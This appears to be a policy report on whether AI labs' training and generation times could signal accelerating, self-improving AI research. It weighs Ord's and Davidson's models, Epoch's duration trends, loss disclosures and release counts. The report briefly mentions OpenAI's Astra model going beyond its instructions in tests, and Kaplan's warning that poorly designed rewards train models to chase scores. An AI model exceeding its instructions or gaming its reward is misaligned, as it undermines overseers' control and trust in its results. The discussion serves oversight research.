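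Capability can become infinite in Davidson's spreadsheet because retraining there is continuous, with no minimum length for a cycle. If every run had to last at least a week, Ord's theorem implies that capability would never become infinite, let alone in 16 months. But it could still rise a very long way before such a minimum made much difference, so the 16 months are better read as the time to a very large improvement than as the date of a singularity.

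### What has changed since early 2025

Davidson's three-month figure may still be roughly right. It is consistent with the known dates for Gemini 4's pretraining, but other inputs have changed.

How much retraining slows acceleration depends partly on the strength of the feedback. Li and colleagues use central estimates from the 2026 working paper that give an exponent r of 1.39, while Davidson's five doublings imply 1.2. At 1.39, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software. Retraining adds one more doubling, for a total of 3.6, so acceleration takes about 40% longer, compared with 20% longer at 1.2.

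Automation has also arrived quickly. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the working paper, reports that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Five months is less than two of Davidson's training runs, which leaves little time to shorten runs step by step. If the rest of the work is automated as fast, the pessimistic spreadsheet may be closer to the truth than the argument about doublings. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI measured 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday in mid-August, but OpenAI acknowledged that growth in computing power made the result harder to interpret and that people still had to direct the work. Clark (2026) observes in *Automating AI Research* that many research tasks, such as cleaning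 data and launching experiments, take a person only a few hours, which is within the range that AI systems can now handle alone. These tasks may be easier to automate than the rest.

Training now takes up a larger part of the cycle too. Davidson compared a three-month training run with a gap of one to two years between frontier models. Google presented the first Gemini 4 model about ten and a half months after Gemini 3 Pro. If a run still takes three months, it fills more than a quarter of the gap, up from between an eighth and a quarter, so shortening it would save a larger share of the cycle.

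Davidson has since worked on a broader model that includes feedback between different fields of research and from economic growth to research budgets. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in a simple simulation, full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change that result if automation advances fast enough. Ord uses this paper as an example of the economic approach he wants to correct, but his theorem applies more to the word "singularity" than to the prediction of very fast growth.

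### Improvements that need no retraining

AI systems can often improve without going through the slow loop that the argument has assumed so far. Developers can improve the software around a model, write better instructions for it, fine-tune it briefly or make it cheaper to run. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis which found that a single technique of this kind often improved a model in a particular field as much as five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as 100 times would. Davidson's model with retraining leaves out such gains, which he says could allow a very fast explosion without any new training from scratch.

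In early 2025, Eth and Davidson could still describe fine-tuning as far shorter than pretraining, though they expected it to take longer in the future. Post-training time has become more important since then, because much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which lets a lab produce several stronger models from one base model.

Li and colleagues say that their proof does not cover a system with an additional channel through which improvements feed back immediately. Ord's theorem is harder to avoid, because even rewriting a model's scaffold takes a few seconds, and a minimum of a few seconds rules out a singularity just as a minimum of a year does. But nobody would find such a short minimum reassuring, since a loop that takes ten seconds can run more than 8,000 times in a day.

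The importance of cycle length depends on how far the quick loops can go before they need a new model. Ord's view that they will soon stall is plausible, but he supports it with an argument rather than measurements. If he is right, pretraining and long reinforcement-learning runs determine how fast AI improves over any period longer than a few months. Otherwise, a lab could report a steady pretraining time throughout an intelligence explosion.

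### Data, experiments and computing power

Other critics think that other obstacles will slow AI research before training time does. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio*, the 2026 working paper lists training times among several obstacles, along with shortages of computing power and data, diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

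The argument over data is about how much real-world experience an AI needs. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson argues that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI requires. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about 20 hours. Davidson concludes that researchers could probably find a more efficient way for AI to learn, and then train it mostly on material that other models produce. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, replies that much of the data needed does not exist yet. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he thinks it would take months to collect enough, the first attempt would fail, and such delays would lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for frontier labs, says that a shortage of human experts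 already limits how fast the company can work.

In his 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*, the researcher Nathan Lambert made the related argument that progress depends on people who explore data and follow hunches, and that labs had too little computing power to give AI researchers large amounts of it. He expected people and AI to work together for at least a few years, without an autonomous take-off. A reader replied beneath the essay that the forecasts Lambert was attacking already assumed AI systems that could do all of this work, including following hunches. The dispute was therefore about when such systems would arrive, and Anthropic's jump from 1% to 26% suggests that Lambert underestimated the speed.

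Computing power is a more serious problem for the theory. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and past gains in software came while the supply of chips was growing fast. Eth and Davidson first estimate the returns to software research at 1 to 4, where anything above 1 means acceleration, but they lower the range to 0.5 to 2 to account for a fixed supply of chips. They also see ways around the shortage. Better software lets each experiment use less computing power, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But the lowest third of the revised range is below 1, and at those values there is no explosion, whatever the length of a training run.

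These objections weaken the use of training times as evidence for Ord's argument more than they weaken the argument itself. The generation time includes time spent collecting data or waiting for experiments, so a data shortage could keep the cycle long. Suppose a lab needs six months to gather data and three to train. If it halves the training time, the cycle shrinks from nine months to seven and a half, a cut of about 17%. A regulator who saw only the training time would think the lab had doubled its speed. Transformer also reports research finding that labs use most of their research and development computing for producing data and internal research rather than for final training runs. Reports that begin on the first day of the main run would miss most of this activity.

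### What is left for measurement to do

Ord points out that no finite run of data can confirm that an explosion is under way or rule one out, because both conditions in his theorem concern the whole future. Suppose a lab reports generation times of 180, 90 and 45 days. If the times keep halving for ever, infinitely many generations fit into 360 days. If they stop falling at 30 days, there is no singularity, yet the lab's three reports would be the same. Growth figures have the same problem. Capability that rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after looks explosive, but if the growth rate keeps rising by the same amount each month, capability never reaches a singularity.

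Ord doesn't think a singularity is likely either. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he said that self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. His concern about speed doesn't depend on an explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the progress curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace, along with many of the dangers of an explosion.

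That weakens the most dramatic reason for collecting generation times, which is to see a singularity coming, but there are more ordinary reasons to collect them. A tenfold speed-up has to come from shorter cycles, larger gains per cycle or both, and outsiders could use dates to work out how much comes from shorter cycles. The length of the cycle also changes forecasts enough to matter to a government. In Davidson's model with N = 3, a lab whose runs last 100 days at the moment of full automation reaches the end of the curve in 16 months, while a lab with 30-day runs gets there in 10 months. At present, outsiders would have to guess which case is closer to a given lab. If reported times fell for years and then levelled off, that would also be some evidence of a floor on cycle length, though a later breakthrough could lower it.

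To be useful in this way, the dates would need to be reported with other figures. Eth and Davidson recommend that companies measure their software progress continuously and disclose it to trusted third parties. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that the available evidence is too thin to forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of it comes from whatever companies choose to release. The 2026 working paper calls for mandatory reports on the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress, the division of research spending and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). That list does not include cycle length, so a regulator with only those four figures could see that a lab's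 pace of progress had doubled, but not whether each new model was a bigger improvement or new models were coming twice as often.

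## What outsiders already know about training times

Labs seldom give dates for their training runs, so outsiders have relied on estimates of run duration and counts of releases. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published records of their pretraining loss. These records show how good successive base models became, but reveal little about how long each one took to train.

### Estimated run durations

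The best available estimate of the trend in training times comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of notable AI models. Its researchers looked at 38 language models released after 2020 that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they came out and had an estimated training time in the database. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date, which assumes that training time grows by the same factor every year. That factor was about 1.4 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), which means training times double roughly every two years.

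The largest runs in this sample were therefore getting longer, whereas Ord's theorem is about cycles that get shorter. A run is only part of a cycle, so the full cycle could still have shortened, but a regulator would find no early signs of acceleration in these figures.

The sample is the weak point because durations are missing for many models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, a separate analysis that draws on data from mid-2025 and earlier, had estimates of both training compute and training time for only 19 of 42 frontier models. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a 2023 student project, merged several of Epoch's datasets into a list of 746 runs. It was written in a mentorship programme that paired Epoch's researchers with Harvard students. Only 95 of the runs were usable, mostly because the datasets did not include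 the length of the others. The student also emailed AI researchers to ask about their practice, but many did not answer, and many of those who did said they could not reveal the information.

The longest usable run in that project, from 2019, lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. Average run length showed no relationship with the year, although the longest run of each year tended to get longer. This is compatible with Epoch's trend, because Epoch looked only at the largest models of their time and the student's list included many small ones.

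### How long a run is worth continuing

Epoch does not expect runs to keep getting longer indefinitely, because a lab that starts a long run commits itself to the methods and chips it has at the start. Suppose a lab must have a model ready by a fixed date. An early start gives it more training time, while a late start gives it better algorithms and cheaper chips. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years that ends on the deadline achieves an amount of training proportional to

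L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. A longer run would have achieved more if the lab had started it later.

Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. Together these give a growth rate of ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year, and the best length for a training run is the inverse, about 0.71 years (8.6 months), with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If run durations kept growing at the same rate, frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's other analysis assumes that runs much longer than a year are unlikely, and its central estimate for when runs will reach a year is March 2029.

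The same formula gives a shorter limit when research speeds up. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the best length for a training run would fall to about 4.6 months. Eth and Davidson's economic argument supports the same conclusion, so shorter runs could be an effect of faster progress as well as a cause of it.

Labs may not plan like this at all. In the 2023 project's data, the average run used chips that were two and a half years out of date, whereas a lab that delayed training to get better chips would be expected to use newer ones. Chips also improve in jumps every year or two, and a lab can keep using them after a run ends, so buying them late is less of a disadvantage than the theory assumes. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the project's author that hardware and software progress were too hard to predict for researchers to plan around. They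 also claimed that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing the hardware partway through. Even so, the recorded runs were consistent with all of Epoch's proposed limets except the shortest, 5.4 months. The limits are therefore more useful as rough ceilings than as descriptions of how labs decide.

Epoch's trend also fits poorly with what people close to the field believe about recent runs. Traced back from May 2027, the trend implies that a typical frontier run in December 2026 should last more than seven months. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts outside estimates for the very largest runs at three to four months. If those estimates are right, run durations stopped growing well before they reached Epoch's limit, and may have begun to fall. But the estimates are guesses too, and could equally be wrong. The start and end dates of each lab's latest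 run would resolve the disagreement.

### Counting releases

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, remarked that labs whose AI was helping to improve itself should ship products faster over time. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the idea by counting the major models that five labs released from the start of 2023 to mid-2026. It also plotted a rolling total of releases over the previous four quarters.

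By that measure, Anthropic's rate roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled. SwiftAlerts concluded that these two labs were accelerating and the other three were not. It described Google as flat until a burst in 2026, DeepSeek as steady and Meta as in decline.

The counts themselves give less support to that division. Subtracting the last four quarters from each lab's total leaves the number of releases in the ten quarters before them:

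| Lab | Releases, early 2023 to mid-2025 | Average per year in that period | Releases, mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 2.8 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 2.4 | 5 |
| Google | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Meta | 7 | 2.8 | 0 |

Google's release rate rose by a factor of 2.5, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's roughly doubled. Google's four Gemini 4 models in the autumn make it harder to dismiss its burst of releases in the spring of 2026 as a temporary catch-up, and without that explanation, Google appears to have been accelerating. The counts are very small, though. If DeepSeek had released one more model in the last year, its rate would have more than doubled too.

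What counts as a release matters just as much. SwiftAlerts excluded minor updates so that a lab could not gain by giving them new version numbers, but its list includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which look like intermediate versions. SwiftAlerts acknowledges that reasonable people would draw the line elsewhere. It also acknowledges that more money, better management or a decision to release more often could produce the same pattern as self-improvement.

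As with Gemini 4, several of the counted releases may share one base model. SwiftAlerts counts GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as three major OpenAI models, but loss figures that OpenAI published five months later suggest that all three had very similar base models.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was an unusually large disclosure. The company released the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. Log-perplexity is the pretraining loss, averaged over tokens. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a value of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 37%, and a value of 0.76 means about 47%.

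GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and he expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants labs to use this measure, along with others, to agree on limits that none would pass until they could monitor their models better.

METR quickly worked out how fast OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures and estimated from the data that the slope changed in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

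The ratio depends heavily on an unusually slow period before the break. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than the slow line would give in three years, and then hardly changed until the end of 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though they were released almost three years apart. The record therefore looks more like a large drop, a long plateau and a steep decline than a steady trend that suddenly became seven times as fast.

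gw argues that publicly known events explain most of the descent. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers went on finding improvements that it could not yet use at full size. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated ideas and a large stock of unused computing power in quick succession. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the explanation to beat.

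OpenAI gives a similar explanation in a footnote, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power and only in smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. If that is right, the steep line may partly be a one-time recovery, and its slope would be a poor guide to 2027. But a lab that has just learned to use AI in designing its base models could speed up again.

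The measurements may also be unreliable. According to Mowshowitz, Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the held-out dataset is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so a model that uses them can have a higher loss per token even if it predicts text equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for this, some of the plateau after GPT-4 could hide real progress.

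Comparisons between companies are even harder. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could make that comparison only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that labs might have to report the loss per byte of text instead, and would need new shared test data.

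### What the loss figures reveal about time

OpenAI's post does not give the start date, finish date or length of any run. METR plotted the losses against release dates, which can distort the pace. Suppose a lab finishes training two base models exactly a year apart. It takes six months to release the first and two months to release the second, so the releases are only eight months apart. The loss then appears to fall 50% faster when measured by release date than when measured by the date training finished. Delays like that could hardly create a sevenfold change by themselves, but OpenAI has not published the dates that would show how much they contributed.

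Using the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw made a rough guess at the interval between two generations. Assuming that GPT-6.2, or an internal model with the same base, produced one of OpenAI's mathematical results, gw estimates that GPT-6.2's base came five to six months after Spud. That would be an estimate of OpenAI's pretraining generation time, but it also depends on an executive's remark and a code name, and OpenAI could give the actual interval by publishing two dates.

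The loss record is more useful for identifying generations of base models than for timing them. A base model's loss does not reflect fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so two releases with nearly the same loss may well share a base, while a clear fall in loss suggests a new one. This helps outsiders avoid counting every new version as a new pretraining run. The evidence is not conclusive, because a lab could train a new base that is no better than the old one.

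Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he identified drawbacks in using loss as a limit, above all that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

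According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by a Chinese technology site, Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index from Epoch that combines many capability tests. OpenAI's models came out as follows:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

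GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. A regulator would have seen almost no progress between them from the losses alone, and might have assumed several complete training cycles from the release dates alone. OpenAI seems to have gone through the post-training loop at least twice and improved its models a great deal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Neither the losses nor the capability scores show how long that training took.

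Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A limit based on loss alone would also have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan warns that labs could game such a limit, and that it might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. Lorica notes that labs could also use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods.

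### Why compute totals do not fill the gap

Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations of training compute, and many used far less, according to IT之家. This looks like a way to work out training time, but it needs two further numbers:

run duration = total compute / (number of chips × operations per second that each chip achieves)

If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 100,000 chips would complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and 25,000 chips would take about 116 days. Both runs would fit Kaplan's statement. The speed sustained per chip is also uncertain, because it depends on how well the chips work together and how much time the lab loses to failures.

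For some models, outsiders can estimate these numbers from satellite images, chip purchases or remarks by staff. But a lab may spread one run over several sites, use only part of a cluster, or add chips partway through. Epoch AI notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. An error in the estimated number of chips leads to a similar percentage error in the estimated duration. Such errors matter because Epoch is trying to detect a yearly change of 40%.

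Outsiders sometimes see more than they can publish. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR's researchers interview staff and review sensitive internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the researchers concluded Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then removed much of the supporting material from the public version. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Without that material, nobody outside the review can tell how much of the doubling came from shorter cycles and how much from bigger gains.

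### What labs still do not publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their voluntary disclosure of 100 kinds of information about how they build, test and distribute their leading models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

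Scores fell partly because the test changed. Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, none of which scored well. Six companies, including Anthropic, did not submit their own reports, so the researchers had to find the information themselves. But most companies that appeared in both years also scored lower. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies overall, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. A company that volunteers a figure one year can withhold it the next, and outsiders would then be unable to track it over time.

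The 2023 and 2024 editions of the index listed training duration, along with the amount of hardware and the energy used, among the things a transparent company should disclose. But a company could meet that standard by giving one number for one model, which would not show when the next run began or what happened between the two runs.

Companies that release their weights are not reliably more open about training. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 points, although outsiders can download and study many of their models. The weights do not show how long a run took, how many times it failed or when researchers began to use the result. The day-by-day account of Olmo 3 is therefore valuable more because its developers chose to record how long each stage took, including lost time, than because the model is open.

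Gemini 4 is one of the better documented closed models, but outsiders cannot tell from Google's statements in July and September when its pretraining began or exactly when it ended. They also cannot tell how long post-training took, because some of it may have overlapped with pretraining and Google continued to develop later versions after the first release. For OpenAI's recent models, outsiders know the loss of each base model but can only guess how long the runs took. For Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic publishes a knowledge cutoff, which shows only that training did not end before that date.

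Outsiders know less about the work around the main runs. Labs do not normally publish how long they spend on small experiments, how much time they lose to abandoned runs, or when post-training with verifiable rewards starts and stops. They also usually do not publish when their own staff begin to use a new model, a date that would help outsiders check compliance as well as forecast. One of the measures Kaplan proposes instead of a limit on loss is a delay before a lab deploys a frontier model internally to help build its successor. Outsiders could not check such a delay without knowing when the model was ready and when the lab began using it for that work.

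## What reported times would reveal about the pace of capability gains

A regulator that collected generation times would mainly want to know whether AI was improving faster. The times alone can't answer that, because pace also depends on how much better each model is than the one before:

pace = gain per generation / generation time

The pace of capability gains is the number of points a lab's models gain on some capability index per unit of time. A lab that gains ten points every 120 days and one that gains five points every 60 days both improve by one point every 12 days. If a lab moved from the first schedule to the second, its reported generation time would halve, but its pace would stay the same. If instead a lab's gains per generation rose from ten points to 20 while its cycle stayed at 120 days, its pace would double with no change in its reported times.

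Two labs can improve their models at the same pace but pose different risks. Ord argues that larger jumps between released models deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that models of intermediate power cause. By that argument, a single gain of ten points is worse than two gains of five. A regulator therefore needs to know the size of each gain and the time it took, as well as the ratio between them.

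### How soon a trend would show

Supporters of reporting hope above all for early warning of capability gains. How early that warning would come depends on how long training and post-training take and how much those times vary.

Ord gives an example of generation times falling steadily, in which each loop is 10% shorter than the last. If a lab's cycles started at 120 days and shrank at this rate, the next three would take about 108, 97 and 87 days. Real cycles would be less regular, because clusters fail, data arrives late and some runs have to restart. Suppose such accidents typically push each cycle 20% above or below the trend.

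An analyst would take the logarithm of each reported time, which turns a constant percentage fall into a straight line, and fit a line to the results. The true slope is ln 0.9, or about −0.105 per cycle. If the analyst already knows that the usual variation is 20%, the uncertainty in the slope after n cycles is

0.2 / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

The trend is statistically significant at the usual 5% level once the slope is at least 1.96 times its uncertainty. Chance alone would produce a slope that steep, upwards or downwards, less than one time in 20. That ratio is 1.67 after five cycles and 2.20 after six, so the trend becomes significant after about six cycles, which take 562 days. If the first cycle lasts 30 days, six cycles are still needed, but they take 141 days.

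Other assumptions give different answers:

| First cycle | Each cycle is shorter by | Typical random variation | Cycles needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 10% | 20% | 6 | 562 days |
| 120 days | 10% | 10% | 4 | 413 days |
| 120 days | 30% | 20% | 3 | 263 days |
| 300 days | 10% | 20% | 6 | 1,406 days |
| 30 days | 10% | 20% | 6 | 141 days |
| 30 days | 10% | 40% | 9 | 184 days |

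These figures are averages, and random variation could hide the trend for longer. After six cycles, the test would detect a 10% decline per cycle only about 60% of the time. After seven, which would take 626 days if the first cycle takes 120, it would detect the decline about 80% of the time. An analyst who had to estimate the usual variation from the same few reports would also need about seven cycles.

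In the 120-day example, a regulator would also confirm the acceleration only after it had been under way for a year and a half. The sixth cycle takes about 71 days, so if the gain per generation has stayed the same, the lab is by then improving 1.7 times as fast as when cycle times began to fall.

Reports from several labs would help if the labs all sped up together. If five labs followed the same trend, four cycles each, or 413 days, would be enough to detect it. But if the regulator tested each lab separately, there would be a 23% chance of mistaking noise for a trend in at least one of the five.

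For pretraining, even 120 days may be too short a starting point. Starting from 300 days, roughly the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4, six cycles would take almost four years. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told Gladstone AI, an American company that studies AI risks, that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, would begin in earnest within three to twelve months unless governments slowed it down. The Russian site iXBT reported their estimate in October 2026 in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*. If the specialists are right, a trend in pretraining times would become clear only after recursive self-improvement was under way.

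Post-training times would reveal a trend sooner than pretraining times, though they probably vary more, since a lab can extend reinforcement learning at will, as the Olmo team did. Even with 40% variation, a decline that starts from 30-day cycles would show up in about six months, a third of the time needed in the 120-day example. But such a decline would also mean less, because several quick rounds of post-training may exhaust what one base model can offer. Post-training times are more useful for early warning, while pretraining times are better for checking later whether an acceleration has reached the slower loop. Ord admits that neither can show where a trend will stop.

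This assumes that labs report each cycle as it ends. With one filing a year, the 141 days could become more than 500. Reporting each run when it starts would save time, because a regulator could see that runs were starting closer together without waiting for the latest one to finish.

### Other reasons for a shorter or longer cycle

Even a clear trend toward shorter runs would not show that AI was speeding up its own development. The simplest other explanation is that labs spent more on chips. Doubling the number of chips can nearly halve the length of a run, up to the point where adding more stops helping. Alphabet, Google's parent company, will put about $205 billion into AI infrastructure and other initiatives in 2026, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). To account for the effect of extra chips, a regulator would need to know how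 many chips each run used and how much total computing it took.

Training times also fall when a lab trains smaller models. The computing a training run needs is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A model with half the parameters, trained on half the text, needs about a quarter of the computing, so a 120-day run would take about 30 days on the same chips. A lab that concentrated on small models could therefore report rapidly falling times while its best model did not improve. Training a larger model can have the opposite effect. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 as the company's largest and most ambitious pretraining run so far, Playtech reports. If that run took longer than the last one, the reason may have been its size, and the extra time may have brought a larger gain in capability.

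Commercial decisions affect any reported time that ends with a release. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that wider access had to wait while Google strengthened its safeguards in four areas, and that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. The model could already help Google's own researchers during that time, so measuring to the release date would make the generation look longer than it was.

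Cancelled models distort the record more. Google's developers shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro to concentrate on Gemini 4, according to CzechCrunch's *Google po odmlce vrací úder, jeho nová AI má rozdrtit i ChatGPT*. An analyst in iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky* estimates that training a model of that kind can cost up to $400 million. A rule that counted only released models would leave out this second large project, so the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Argon would look like one slow generation. A regulator would have to know about the cancelled model to interpret the gap.

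Labs may also slow down on purpose. Clark reproduces a statement in which senior figures from the main Western labs, including the chief executive of Anthropic and chief scientists or co-founders from Google and OpenAI, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement doesn't commit any lab to a pause. In a more concrete case, OpenAI halted its Astra model at the last moment, according to iDNES.cz, which also notes that the model had gone beyond its instructions in tests. Such a halt delays the release, but it lengthens the generation time only if the lab also stops using the model in its research.

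A real pause could hide an acceleration. Suppose a lab that used to need 120 days for each model now needs 90, but has agreed to wait 30 days between finishing one model and starting the next. Its reported cycle would still be 120 days, so the regulator would see no change, even though the lab could shorten the cycle by a quarter immediately if it abandoned the agreement. For the regulator to see the acceleration, labs would have to report deliberate waits separately from working time.

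Finally, a lab can slow down because it loses access to chips. Suppose a lab rents chips in overseas data centres, export controls cut off its access, and the gap between its major releases doubles from six months to a year. The slowdown would be real, but it would reveal little about how much the lab's models help its researchers. It would also raise the industry's average cycle length, so a regulator who watched only the average could miss another lab that was speeding up.

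### Measures of AI research automation

Many things can change the length of a cycle, so it is more direct to measure how much of the research AI does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of this automation and its effects, none of which is a cycle time. Five depend on experiments, two on staff surveys, three on records of daily work and four on how the company is organised.

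Labs already measure what AI can do by testing models on research tasks such as replicating published papers, and they often publish the results. But real research has vaguer goals than a test, takes longer and involves more coordination between projects. A high score can therefore suggest that automated research is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

Other measures track how labs use their researchers' time and their computing power. Software could record how researchers divide their time. If they spent less of it writing code and designing experiments, and more directing AI systems and reviewing the results, Chan and colleagues would count that as strong evidence of automation. A company could also report how it divides its computing power, since automation may shift chips towards running AI models for its own staff. There are signs of this at Google. *Google заявляет о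 самоулучшающемся ИИ* reports that Vihan Jain, who leads work on recursive self-improvement there, wrote that the feedback speeds up when a post-training team starts asking for a quota of Argon instead of raw chips.

The number of researchers is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Headcount should fall if AI replaces people. But as long as some essential tasks still need a person, AI makes each researcher more valuable, so a lab may keep hiring until automation is almost complete.

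Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring pace. If reaching a given test score takes half the computing it did a year earlier, efficiency has doubled. Chan and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the best score a lab can reach, or whether the improvement came from algorithms, data or larger scale. It also doesn't show whether the lab used the improvement to shorten training or to build a better model. The lab's generation times would help show which.

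Measures of automation generally describe what goes into research, whereas generation times describe part of what comes out. A lab could hand most of its coding to AI, raising its automation figures, and still get no faster because its staff cannot review the code quickly enough or its experiments are waiting for chips. Automation figures should usually change earlier, however, since AI has to take over a task before it can shorten the whole cycle. They therefore give better early warning, and generation times are better for checking whether that warning was right.

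*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, argues that if AI with transformative abilities arrives in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow and governments should track several leading indicators in real time. Its examples are the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone, scores on privately held tests, and researchers' own judgement of how much AI helps them. Pretraining times are poorly suited to real-time tracking because each lab produces a new figure only once every few months, though post-training times are better suited. But the review also recommends using several imperfect signals together, and both kinds of training time would be useful additions because they do not depend on anyone's opinion or on the choice of test.

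It is harder to decide what a government should do when an indicator moves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that there is no agreed level at which measures of automation signal too much risk, and that Anthropic has published several such measures without proposing thresholds that would trigger limits. Sarma and colleagues do offer one trigger, writing that planners who assume advanced AI is a long way off should revise that assumption if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure had reached 26% by August 2026, but it counts work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, which may not be the same as substantial automation.

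Generation times have no natural threshold either. A generation time of forty days could be safe or dangerous, depending on how much the model's capabilities improved in that time.

### What the labs report about themselves

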